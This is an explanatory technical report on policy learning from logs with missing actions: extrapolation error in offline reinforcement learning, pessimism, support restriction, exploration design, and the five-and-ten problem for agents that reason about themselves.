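| 1 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 97.5% |
| 100 | 1.00 | over 99.9% |

Picking the action with the highest estimate favors overestimates even among well-recorded actions, but more data shrink that error. With 1,000 records of each action and results of 0 or 1, the standard errors are about 0.016, and the highest estimate among ten equally good actions is too high by only about 0.024. For actions with no records, the errors stay the same size however long the log is.

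### How value updates spread an error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this problem extrapolation error and show how it grows over a series of decisions. Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, keeps a value Q(s, a) for each state and action. This value estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-looking actions afterward. Each update moves Q(s, a) toward

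r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor at or slightly below 1. The maximum includes actions that nobody took in state s′. If the value of one of them is too high, the error spreads to the value of the recorded action that led to s′, and then to the values of earlier steps.

Suppose the learner chooses among ten untried actions and one recorded action at each of ten steps, with new errors each time and no discounting. Its estimate of the total reward is about 8.1. The best policy would collect 6, and the learned policy collects about 5.

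Fujimoto and colleagues show that Q-learning that keeps its values in a table and trains on fixed records finds the best policy for an altered problem. In that problem, an unrecorded action ends the sequence and gives a reward equal to the value the programmer first entered for it, which never changes.

An initial value chosen before anyone looks at the data can determine every patient's first treatment. In the clinic with two visits, doctors switched every patient with kidney trouble from A to B, and half of those patients recovered. Of the patients who took A twice, 90% recovered. Suppose 84% recover on B at both visits and no other sequence does better. If the programmer sets the initial value for "A despite kidney trouble" to v, the learner's estimate for starting on A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (the larger of 0.5 and v). With v at 0, the estimate is 0.82, and the learned policy starts everyone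 on B. With v at 1, it is 0.92, and the policy starts everyone on A and keeps patients with kidney trouble on it.

Neural networks don't preserve initial values in this way, because training on recorded actions also moves the estimates for similar ones. Fujimoto and colleagues tested a network-based algorithm, DDPG, on a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. The learner never controlled the robot during training and used three kinds of records from another agent:

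- a million steps by an agent whose actions included a lot of random noise
- the steps of an agent that was itself learning from the same records at the same time
- a million steps by a trained expert

In all three tests, the learner performed much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second test is the most surprising, because the gap was large in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and the same records. In the third, the learner soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose values it had overestimated.

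An agent that controls the robot would try such an action, get a poor result and lower the estimate, but an offline learner cannot make that correction. *Off-policy* algorithms can in theory learn from data collected by any policy, but these experiments suggest that they had worked well mainly because the data came from policies close to their own. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar failure on several Atari video games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that generated the data.

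### Two agents with the same experience

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the shared-records experiment on 57 Atari games. An active agent played and learned. A passive agent, with the same kind of network but different random starting weights, trained on the same batches in the same order and usually learned much less.

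The two networks tended to agree about the actions the active agent preferred, but their values for other actions were less closely related. After 100 million steps, the agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

Ostrovski and colleagues then tested possible causes separately. To isolate the effect of the value updates, they trained the passive network toward targets the active network had computed. This removed the overestimation but closed only a small part of the performance gap. The updates therefore widen the gap but are not its main cause.

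The choice of records mattered more. In another test, they froze a trained agent and continued to train an exact copy of it on the original's play. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when they replaced value updates with ordinary regression on the rewards that had followed each action. The regression predicted the rewards for recorded actions well, but the records contained few examples of other actions, and the network's estimates for those were sometimes too high.

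The gap narrowed when the active agent acted randomly more often. Randomness in the game itself made no substantial difference, because it doesn't add new actions to the records. Extra training on the same records made the passive agent worse.

On simple control tasks, the performance gap between the active and passive agents was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. When the passive agent shared all but its last layer with the active agent, it performed just as well. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the gap arises mainly because a flexible network generalizes wrongly from records that leave out relevant actions.

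### Forbidding unsupported actions

The simplest remedy is to take the maximum only over actions recorded for that state. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, if each action always has the same consequence and the records contain complete sequences, this finds the best policy that stays within the records. From any recorded state, the policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. When consequences are random, one example of an action isn't enough, and an exact evaluation may require unlimited data.

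With continuous actions, hardly any action occurs twice, so the practical algorithm, BCQ, uses a second network to propose actions like those in the records, adjusts them slightly, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ matched or outperformed the data-collecting agent in all three robot tests, although copying the expert worked best on the expert's records. In a fourth test, the expert acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert, so it was not just copying the recorded actions.

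A learner prohibited from choosing actions that the records lack can never choose a good action that is missing from them. The prohibition also requires a definition of which actions count as similar to the recorded ones, and if a neural network provides that definition, it is extrapolating.

### Penalizing uncertainty

Pessimism permits unsupported actions but judges each policy by a lower confidence bound. Let V̂(π) be the estimated value of a policy and R(π) a margin of error wide enough that the estimates for all the policies under consideration are within their margins at once. The learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest V̂ − R. If π* is the best policy under consideration, then

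V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − R(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2R(π*)

The first and last steps use the margins, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest lower bound. The value of the learned policy therefore falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the best policy's margin, however poorly the records cover the other policies. If the learner maximized V̂ alone, the shortfall could be as large as R(π*) + R(π̂), and maximizing V̂ tends to select policies with a large R.

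In the example with ten untried actions, suppose the margin is 0.6 for each of them and 0.05 for the recorded action. The untried action with the highest estimate has an average lower bound of 0.21, against about 0.55 for the recorded action, so the learner correctly chooses the recorded action. But if one of the ten were worth 0.9 and the model estimated it perfectly, its lower bound would be 0.30, and the learner would still reject it. The guarantee allows this because twice the untried action's margin is 1.2.

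Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, turn this idea into a method for single decisions, with margins calculated from known propensities. If the best policy's actions have propensities above a fixed floor, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and they prove that no method can achieve a faster rate in the worst case. The propensities of other actions may fall toward zero at any rate, so the method suits logs from algorithms that gradually stop trying actions that seem poor.

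The quotation marks in the title matter because the guarantee still needs overlap for the best policy. Nobody knows that policy beforehand, and Sachdeva and colleagues had already criticized an earlier method for relying on a similar untestable assumption. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) add that pessimism still fails when support is missing and each action has a separate reward model, since records of one action then provide no information about another.

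Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025) tested a pessimistic method under decreasing overlap in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*. The method clips large importance weights and penalizes policies whose weights vary a lot. In one simulation, the logging policy chose at random with probability ε and otherwise followed a rule that strongly favored a few actions, so each of the K actions had a propensity of at least ε/K. As they gradually reduced ε, all the methods got worse, but the pessimistic one stayed ahead of importance weighting, an outcome model and a doubly robust method throughout. Its lead was clearest at moderate overlap. No propensity reached zero, so the simulation tested rare actions but not ones the logging policy could never choose.

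Girard and colleagues also let the method collect its own data on 100 classification datasets that they had converted into decision problems. It did significantly better than one rival, which is optimistic about uncertain actions, on 57 datasets and worse on 4. It did better than another rival on 30 and worse on 34, so pessimism isn't always the better choice when a learner can explore.

### Limiting a policy's exposure

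Sachdeva and colleagues prove how badly plain importance weighting can go wrong when it selects a policy. For any set of policies that includes the logging policy, there are rewards for which the selected policy falls short of the best one by at least

(highest reward − lowest reward) × (largest support divergence in the set)

even with unlimited data. If a learner at the original clinic may consider "always A", whose support divergence (its probability of taking an unsupported action) is 0.3, the possible loss is at least 0.3.

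Their preferred remedy is to consider only policies whose support divergence is below a limit, κ. With κ at 0.1, a policy for the clinic could give A to at most a third of the severe patients. Applying this limit doesn't require a list of the unsupported actions, because one minus the mean importance weight estimates the support divergence.

A computer can impose the limit by shifting the rewards. If an analyst adds k to every recorded reward and subtracts k from the final estimate, the result is

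V̂(π) − k × (1 − mean weight)

On average, this deducts k for each unit of support divergence. In the clinic, the estimate for "always A" becomes 0.56 − 0.3k. Setting k to −1 gives 0.86, the estimate from the start of the report by the second analyst, whose choice of scale was an accidental guess about severe patients. Here the analyst uses the shift deliberately to penalize unsupported actions, and tries several values of k to get an acceptable κ.

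### How three remedies compared

Sachdeva and colleagues compared this approach, policy restriction, with two others. Action restriction forbids all unsupported actions, and reward extrapolation assigns them either the lowest possible reward or one predicted by a model. One test used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. An action was a guess at the class, and the log recorded only whether that guess was right. The logging policy came from a network with 57% accuracy. To create unsupported actions, they shifted the policy's probability toward the most likely classes and set every propensity below 0.01 to zero.

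Action restriction performed poorly, probably because it often ruled out the correct class. Policy restriction and the doubly robust method, which extrapolates with a model, both did well here and on a second dataset built from credit-card records. Withholding some input features from the outcome model made the doubly robust method substantially worse but didn't affect policy restriction, which doesn't use an outcome model. With more training data, action restriction improved the least.

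Researchers usually choose the strength of the restriction by comparing candidate policies on separate records, but those records have the same gaps. Sachdeva and colleagues tried assuming the worst reward for unsupported actions, and also tried a rule called MinSup, which assumes that unsupported actions earn about as much as the least common actions in the log. The table gives the accuracy of policy restriction on CIFAR-10 under each assumption, alongside the accuracy when the experimenters could see all the rewards.

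| Share of actions without support | All rewards visible | MinSup | Worst reward assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| 60% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 69% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| 77% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 84.1% |
| 81% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 83.5% |

The paper labels these figures error rates, but they are highest when all rewards are visible, so they must be accuracies. With MinSup, accuracy fell by less than four points as the unsupported share rose from 43% to 81%. On the credit-card data, the average reward with MinSup was 0.793 with complete support and 0.759 with 80% of actions unsupported.

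Sachdeva and colleagues recommend policy restriction, especially for analysts who distrust their outcome model. The results may be less favorable elsewhere. In the photograph test, a network can learn what a cat looks like from photographs where the logging policy guessed "cat" and apply this to photographs where the policy never would have. What a model learns from mild patients may not apply as well to severe ones.

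### Keeping the existing rule unless a bound favors a change

When past decisions followed a deterministic rule, each case has only one supported action, so a learner restricted to supported actions can only repeat the rule. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) studies this problem using data from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a deterministic rule produces risk scores that help judges decide which arrestees to release before trial.

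A cautious learner can calculate bounds on how much a new rule would improve the average outcome over the existing one, and switch only if the lower bound is above zero. Keeping the existing rule changes nothing, so the choice can't do harm on average as long as the bounds are correct.

In the clinic with severity scores, the existing rule gives A up to a score of 6 and B above it. By the earlier slope calculation, the learner can extend A to every score below 10 if recovery on A is assumed to fall by at most 0.06 per point. It can extend A only to about 7.3 if the assumed limit is 0.10, and to about 6.2 if it is 0.50. The learner needs no data on A above 6, but how far it can extend A depends entirely on the limit assumed for those scores.

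In Dane County, whether to change the scoring rule also depended on how much weight a new violent crime was given, which is a value judgment. The analysis found that the rule could safely classify arrestees as lower risk if that weight was low enough. With a higher weight, the same bounds may not justify a change.

### False beliefs about untaken actions

The experiments with passive agents also show that a learned agent's value for an action reflects that action's results when the agent takes it often. If the agent has never taken the action, the value depends on the network's starting weights, its width and depth, and the results of actions that the network represents as similar. Anyone who uses that value to answer "what if the agent had acted differently?" is relying on those design choices.

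Strong disagreement about an action among several networks trained from different starting weights suggests that the logs lack data on it. Agreement is less informative, because networks of the same design may share the same error. Ostrovski and colleagues argue that a network's tendency to extrapolate wrongly can persist whatever its starting weights.

Once an agent acts on its value estimates, overestimates and underestimates have different consequences. Suppose its usual action is worth 0.5 and another action is worth 0.6. If the agent estimates the other action at 0.8, it takes that action and gets evidence of its real value. If it estimates the other action at 0.3, it never takes it. The usual action still returns 0.5, as expected, so the agent gets no evidence of its mistake.

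Bad luck can produce the same outcome without a bad starting value. Suppose an agent tries an action that succeeds 60% of the time, and gives it up permanently if its observed success rate ever falls below 50%, the known rate of the alternative. The agent abandons the better action with probability 0.4 / 0.6, or two times out of three.

Rothschild showed in 1974 that even a seller who experiments optimally with two prices may end up charging the wrong one forever, which economists call incomplete learning. Each trial of the price that seems worse costs money now, and after a run of bad luck the possible gain from learning more no longer justifies that cost.

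In 1993, Fudenberg and Levine described a version with several decision-makers, which they named self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best given their beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would happen after a move that nobody makes. For example, a shop may never cut its prices because the owner expects a rival to start a price war, when the rival would do nothing.

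The original clinic could be in this position. If its doctors believe that 30% of severe patients would recover on A, they will give these patients B, and half will recover, as the doctors expect. Pessimism guards against overestimating A but does not correct an underestimate, so a pessimistic learner trained on the clinic's records would also choose B, even if 60% of these patients would recover on A.

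Repeated training can make this worse, because if each new policy may use only actions found in the previous policy's log, an action that drops out can never return. Ostrovski and colleagues found that their passive agents improved substantially when 10% to 20% of the training data came from their own play, and that the gap between them and the active agents disappeared at 50%. Playing let the passive agents try actions they had overrated, but an underrated action will be tried only if it is chosen for a reason other than its estimated value.

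## Randomizing while the data are collected

A random draw can lead a system to try an action whose value it underestimates. If every permitted action has at least some minimum probability in every kind of case, the log will have support for any policy that uses only those actions. If the analyst knows the probabilities, unconfoundedness also holds, because unmeasured facts about a case can't influence the draw.

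### The cost and precision of exploration

Suppose a website shows each visitor one of 100 items. It shows the current best item 90% of the time and otherwise draws uniformly from all 100. Each of the other 99 items then has a propensity of 0.1 / 100 = 0.001.

In a million visits, each of these items gets about 1,000 trials. If an item's true click rate is 0.05, its estimate has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.007. If the current best also gets 0.05 clicks per visit and the others get 0.02 on average, showing other items on 99,000 visits loses 0.03 clicks per visit, or 2,970 in total. That is about 6% of the clicks the site would get by always showing the current best.

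| Share of visits with a random draw | Trials of each other item | Standard error | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.022 | 297 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.007 | 2,970 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 0.003 | 11,880 |

Halving the standard error means losing four times as many clicks. But if the site discovers an item with a click rate of 0.07, switching to it gains 0.02 clicks per visit and recovers the 2,970 lost clicks in about 150,000 visits. The same log can also evaluate policies that nobody had thought of when it was collected. A policy that picks a different item for each kind of visitor, and never the current best, matches about 1,000 records, so the standard error of its overall click rate is again about 0.007.

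The original clinic could give A to a random 10% of its severe patients, which would be 30 of its 1,000 patients. If 60% of those 30 recovered, the 95% interval for q would run from about 0.42 to 0.78. This is much narrower than 0 to 1 but doesn't establish that A beats B, which cures half of severe patients. With 10,000 patients and the same recovery rate, the interval would be about 0.54 to 0.66.

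### Recording the propensity of each choice

The website's propensities depend on which item is currently the best, and this can change. Suppose item 1 is the current best for the first 500,000 visits and item 2 for the rest. A sale begins at the same moment and doubles every item's click rate from 0.04 to 0.08. The site shows item 1 about 450,500 times before the sale and 500 times during it, so the plain average of its results is barely above 0.04. With the propensities recorded at each visit, importance weighting gives

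(450,500 × 0.04 / 0.901 + 500 × 0.08 / 0.001) / 1,000,000 = 0.06

which is the correct average for the whole period. Without those propensities, the analyst would have to reconstruct them from old settings or estimate them from the log.

The site should also record the probabilities of the items it did not show, or at least which items were eligible, because an analyst can't tell from the probabilities of the chosen items alone which items had no chance of being shown.

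### Random traffic on commercial websites

Web companies could randomize early on because a poor choice usually did them little harm. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), Li, Chu and colleagues used ten days of visits in which Yahoo's front page featured randomly chosen news articles. The log had about 40 million events, with about 20 articles available at any time. To evaluate a new algorithm, they ran it through the log and kept only the events where it chose the article the visitor had seen.

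This method uses only one event in 20, but it can evaluate algorithms that learn as they go, without showing their choices to any visitor. For one existing policy, the estimated daily click rates were very close to the live ones. The learning algorithms were harder to check because business rules sometimes forced an article onto the live page and the logs didn't record when. Li and colleagues therefore compared the algorithms' relative performance, and the estimates from the random log matched the live results well.

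In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), Bottou, Peters and colleagues randomized a number inside Bing's ad placement system instead of the system's final choice. Thresholds called reserves help determine which ads appear prominently and which move to the sidebar. For five weeks, the system multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and was usually between 0.52 and 1.74. This random number replaces the dose in the importance weights.

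The researchers used 22 million pages with randomized reserves to estimate how different reserves would affect ads, clicks and revenue. Their estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of pages with reserves about 18% lower. The randomized pages showed slightly more prominent ads than pages without randomization, but clicks and revenue did not differ significantly.

The earlier formula for shifted doses applies to the logarithm of the multiplier. Under that formula, the effective sample size is about 65% of the records for an 18% cut in reserves and about 0.5% for a 50% cut. Bottou and colleagues check whether a design explores widely enough by dropping the records with very large weights and calculating worst-case bounds for the missing part. Wide bounds mean that the system should randomize over a broader range. If sampling error is the main problem, running the same experiment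 for longer is enough. Neither change would show how advertisers might respond to permanently lower reserves, because the experiment varied the reserves from page to page.

Companies later released logs with known propensities for outside researchers to use. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) describes a log of banner ads filled with randomly placed products. It notes that such randomization is affordable in display advertising but much more costly in web search.

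In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released logs from two policies that ran side by side for a week on a Japanese fashion site. One chose items uniformly at random. The other used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible click rate for each item from a probability distribution based on the clicks so far, then chooses the items with the highest draws. Saito and colleagues had this policy's parameters, which let them compute the propensities by simulation.

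With two logs, researchers could estimate one policy's click rate from the other's log and compare the estimate with the rate the policy achieved. When Saito and colleagues estimated the random policy's rate from 300,000 Thompson-sampling records, a doubly robust method with reduced weights was the most accurate. With 10,000 records, an outcome model alone was the most accurate in two of the three campaigns. In the largest campaign, the click rate was 0.35% for random choice and 0.50% for Thompson sampling, so the 1.37 million random recommendations produced about 2,000 fewer clicks than Thompson sampling would have.

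### Choosing the logging probabilities

Uniform draws are wasteful if the analyst already knows something about the target policy or the rewards. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, look for the logging policy that minimizes the mean squared error of importance weighting when rewards are 0 or 1. Write μ(a) for the success rate of action a. With full support and a single kind of case, the variance is

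(1/n) × { Σₐ π(a)² μ(a) / π₀(a) − V(π)² }

The best choice of π₀ depends on what the analyst knows beforehand.

| Target policy | Success rates | Best logging policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Unknown | Uniform |
| Unknown | Known | All actions, with higher probabilities for those that succeed more often |
| Known | Unknown | The target policy itself |
| Known | Known | Proportional to π(a) × √μ(a) |

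The designs in the first three rows minimize the worst-case error, while the one in the last row minimizes the actual error. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one action to another must leave the sum unchanged. This requires π(a)² μ(a) / π₀(a)² to be the same for every action, which gives the formula in the table.

For example, suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and the target policy picks the better one only 10% of the time. The best logging policy picks it 25% of the time. This design needs 24% fewer records than running the target policy to reach the same precision, and it raises the average reward during data collection from 0.18 to 0.30. If the target policy always takes the same action in a given kind of case, running it is the best design.

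The preference for successful actions depends on how the analyst scores the results. Failures scored as 0 add nothing to the weighted sum, however large their weights, so the successes cause most of the variance. If failure counts as −1 and success as 0, the best probabilities are proportional to π(a) × √(1 − μ(a)), which favors actions that fail. A doubly robust estimator with an accurate outcome model removes this dependence on scoring. With such an estimator, data collection should concentrate on actions with variable results, and the best design in this example would be the target policy itself. Douglas and colleagues leave such estimators for future work.

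For several candidate target policies, their formula replaces π(a) with the root mean square of the candidates' probabilities. When the success rates are uncertain estimates, they recommend moving each estimate toward the average for that kind of case, and moving it halfway if the errors vary as much as the true rates do.

Even imperfect estimates can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. One of their simulations had 10,000 actions and a target policy that chose among the ten best. Choosing among the ten actions ranked highest by noisy estimates gave about the same accuracy with 1,000 records as drawing uniformly from all the actions gave with 100,000.

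### When leaving out an action lowers the error

Like clipping, leaving out an action with a very small propensity adds bias but reduces variance, so it can lower the error in a small sample. Suppose the target policy takes one action 5% of the time, every action succeeds 5% of the time, and the logging policy gives that action a propensity of 0.001. Leaving it out lowers the typical error from 0.013 to 0.007 with 1,000 records, but raises it from 0.0004 to 0.0025 with a million.

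Douglas and colleagues prove that including an action lowers the error if its propensity is above

1 / [μ(a) × (n P(x) + 1)]

where nP(x) is the expected number of records for that kind of case. Here the threshold is about 0.02 with 1,000 records and 0.00002 with a million. An action below the threshold may still be worth including.

This is a poor reason to give up support. The calculation relies on an assumed success rate for an action, which can't be checked if the log never contains that action. A low error can also be meaningless. For example, if the log contains only actions that the target policy never takes, the estimate is always zero and has no variance. Douglas and colleagues therefore require support when they derive their best designs. In their simulations, uniform logging over a shortlist sometimes did best when the list left out actions that the target policy used, but it never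 beat the full-support formula.

### Logs with changing propensities

Analysts often pool logs from several periods. Suppose an action was unavailable for the first 1,000 decisions and had a propensity of 0.1 for the next 1,000. The system took it 100 times, and it succeeded 60 times. Giving each success a weight of 10 and dividing by all 2,000 decisions gives an estimated success rate of 0.3, half the observed rate. The analyst can instead divide by the 1,000 decisions when the action was available, or use its average propensity of 0.05 and a weight of 20. Both give 0.6, but they assume that the action would have done equally well in the first period. In the example with the sale, using average propensities would have hidden the difference between the two periods.

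Adaptive experiments change their propensities in response to earlier results, which can bias a plain average. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and the experiment tries it a second time only if the first trial succeeds. The recorded success rate is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.375 instead of the true 0.5. Importance weighting would correct this if the experiment had kept some known chance of a second trial after a failure.

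According to *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (Kato and Kaneko, 2020), several earlier methods for adaptive data assume that propensities settle at values strictly between 0 and 1. An algorithm that gradually abandons poor actions violates this assumption. Kato and Kaneko instead assume that propensities stay fixed within large batches, and they combine the estimates from each batch, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Their method allows an action to have zero propensity in some batches, but it requires the mix of cases and the distribution of each action's results to stay the same throughout.

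How fast a propensity shrinks strongly affects the precision of an estimate. The next table shows, after a million decisions, the precision of plain importance weighting for an action with a success rate of 0.05.

| Propensity at decision t | Expected trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.007 |
| 1/√t | 2,000 | 0.006 |
| 1/t | 14 | 0.158 |

With a propensity of 1/t, the standard error never shrinks, because the weights grow as fast as the number of decisions. With 1/√t it does shrink, but halving it takes 16 times as many decisions. A fixed floor avoids both problems, but the system must keep choosing actions that look worse. For the website, a floor of 0.001 means showing an item other than the current best on at least 9.9% of visits for as long as the floor applies.

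Tran-The and colleagues propose exploring only the actions that existing data don't cover, which can reduce the number of clicks lost. If old records already cover 90 of the website's 99 other items, exploring the remaining nine at the same propensity loses about 270 clicks per million visits instead of 2,970. The benefit depends on the old estimates still being accurate, since any error in them affects later decisions.

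### Gaps that randomization leaves

Some actions are too harmful to randomize, such as giving penicillin to patients who are allergic to it. A law that forbids an action usually forbids randomized trials of it too. In both cases, the analyst still has to rely on an outcome model or bounds.

Rare cases also remain poorly covered. If one kind of visitor makes up 1 in 10,000 visits, a million visits include 100 from that kind. An item with a propensity of 0.001 then has about a 90% chance of never appearing in those 100 visits. Under Douglas and colleagues' condition, including the item is guaranteed to lower the error only if its propensity is above about 0.2, and the site can't give more than a few items such a high propensity at once.

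A new action is missing from every old log, however well the system explored. Yahoo's editors refreshed their pool of articles hourly, and the site's random traffic gave each article roughly 8,000 showings an hour. At a propensity of 0.001, an article would need a million visits to get 1,000 showings, and by then the article might be out of date. A system that keeps adding actions therefore has to keep randomizing, and it may need to give new actions higher propensities than old ones.

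## Actions that are logically impossible rather than unobserved

In every gap so far, the missing action was logically possible. The clinic's doctors never gave A to severe patients, but they could have. The problem is harder when a decision-maker knows enough about itself to work out what it will do. Suppose a computer program has a copy of its own code and can prove theorems about it. If it proves that it will take one action, then supposing it takes another contradicts what it has proved. But to choose well, it still has to judge what the other action would lead to.

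### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent knows its own program and knows that it gets whichever bill it takes. The program spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y". If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

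No such proof seems possible, so we would expect the agent to end up with $10. But if the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5.

The trouble is that in formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "if I take $10, I get nothing" and "if I take $10, I get a million dollars" are both true. Similarly, anything follows from a contradiction, which is called the principle of explosion.

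Call S the statement "if I take $5 I get 5, and if I take $10 I get 0". The agent comes to prove S as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent's search will find it, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the $5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
3. The agent knows its own program, so it can work through the first two steps itself. This proves "if S has a proof, then S is true".
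4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, establishes that a formal system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement. The agent's system therefore proves S.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although every step is valid. Thinking longer would not help the agent. Looking at the result would not help either, because the agent expected to get 5 and did.

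Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* works through a case in which a malicious proof searcher gives the agent a valid but spurious proof. UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a proposed theory of choice for such agents. Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies the same problem in agents with "too much self-knowledge".

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument depends on an agent that responds to only one kind of proof. Demski and Garrabrant concede part of this, since their program takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. They also consider an agent that acts on whatever proof it finds first. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the correct proof is very short. But if the payout rule is replaced with an equivalent one that is harder to analyze, the correct proof becomes longer while the spurious one hardly changes,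 so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

### The same problem with probabilities

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a related problem. To find the expected result of taking the $10, it might use the conditional probability

P(result | take $10) = P(result and take $10) / P(take $10)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, both numbers on the right are zero and the answer is undefined. Standard Bayesian theory makes this hard to avoid because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that knows its own program would already know its choice. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops the assumption that an agent can carry out every relevant computation. Demski and Garrabrant caution that an agent without this ability may still run into the problem.

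*A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory* (Pruss, 2026) describes a perfectly rational person who will receive $5 if a coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails. The person can leave the coin fair or load it so that tails has a probability of 3/4. The fair coin is worth $3 on average and the loaded coin $2, so the person leaves it fair. But then the probability of loading the coin is zero, and the probabilities conditional on loading it, which the $2 average depends on, are undefined. Without that average, nothing guarantees which option the person will choose, so the probability of loading may be above zero, in which case the average can be calculated again.

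In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) avoid the division by zero by assuming that the agent's model of the world is "action-positive", meaning it gives every available action a probability above zero. This is positivity applied to an agent's beliefs about itself. They also assume that the agent follows a deterministic policy, and they acknowledge that the model then doesn't match reality.

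### What the agent has in common with the clinic

In both problems, no evidence can correct a belief about the untaken action. By the two-worlds argument, the clinic's records are consistent with any recovery rate for severe patients on A. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same problem in agents that learn. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a simulated betting market. Traders with false beliefs usually lose money and influence. But a bet on what happens if the agent takes the $10 is called off whenever the agent takes the $5. A trader who bets that the $10 is worthless therefore never loses, and the agent may never learn to take it.

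As Garrabrant points out, the mistaken trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10. It is not enough for the market to assign that action a positive probability. An action-positive model makes the calculation possible, but the resulting belief can still be wrong.

Both cases therefore need something added. The clinic's analyst can add a slope limit, an outcome model or new data, but it is less clear what the agent can add.

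### Five differences from an untried treatment

**New data.** The clinic's analyst assumes that there is a fact about how severe patients would fare on A, and the clinic could learn about it by giving A to some of them. The agent can't test its own choice this way. If a different program takes the $10 and gets $10, that is evidence about the first agent only if we assume that swapping the program leaves everything else the same.

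**Definition and estimation.** A causal model defines the effect of a treatment without conditioning on anyone's having received it. Everitt and colleagues compare two ways to predict a result e from an action a when there is a hidden state s:

P(e | a) = Σₛ P(s | a) P(e | s, a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) P(e | s, a)

The first formula treats the action as evidence about the hidden state, so it requires P(s | a), which is undefined if a has probability zero. The second represents setting the action from outside, which leaves the probability of each hidden state unchanged. It still requires P(e | s, a), but a causal model can specify this as part of how the world works. For severe patients on A, this quantity is defined, but we can't estimate it from the data.

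It is less clear that the second formula works for the agent. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that it requires a diagram in which the action is a single item that someone could set, but an accurate description of the agent would contain the many transistors that produce the action. Pruss adds that setting an action to a value it cannot have is still supposing something impossible. Suppose perfectly rational people get a one-cent bonus. If a person is perfectly rational by nature, the bonus is certain, so loading the coin is worth $2.01. But someone who loads the coin isn't perfectly rational, so loading it is worth $2.00. Supposing that the person loads the coin does not settle which figure is right.

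The clinic's analyst can be wrong about A without changing how the doctors acted, but the agent's estimate helps determine its own action. A single trial of the avoided action would have exposed the self-sustaining false beliefs described earlier, whereas S in the five-and-ten problem is true because the agent acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the right answer looks obvious to us because we are outside the problem. We have already divided the world into an agent and a rule that turns its choice into money, so we can put "$10" into the rule and read off the result. The agent cannot observe this division from inside.

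The clinic gets its bounds from the worst and best of the consistent worlds that fit its records. No consistent world fits an inconsistent supposition, so it has no worst or best case. If the agent has proved that it won't take the $10, then supposing that it does implies that the payoff is 0, that it is 10 and that it is a million. Assuming that payoffs lie between 0 and 10 doesn't help, because the supposition also implies that they don't.

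Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, show how this can mislead a procedure that evaluates another program. The program always chooses Low, which yields 1, while Medium would yield 2 and High would yield 3. The procedure looks for a proof that some action leads to 3 and happens to check Medium first. Because the program provably never chooses Medium, the statement "if it chooses Medium, it gets 3" is provable, and the procedure reports Medium as the best choice.

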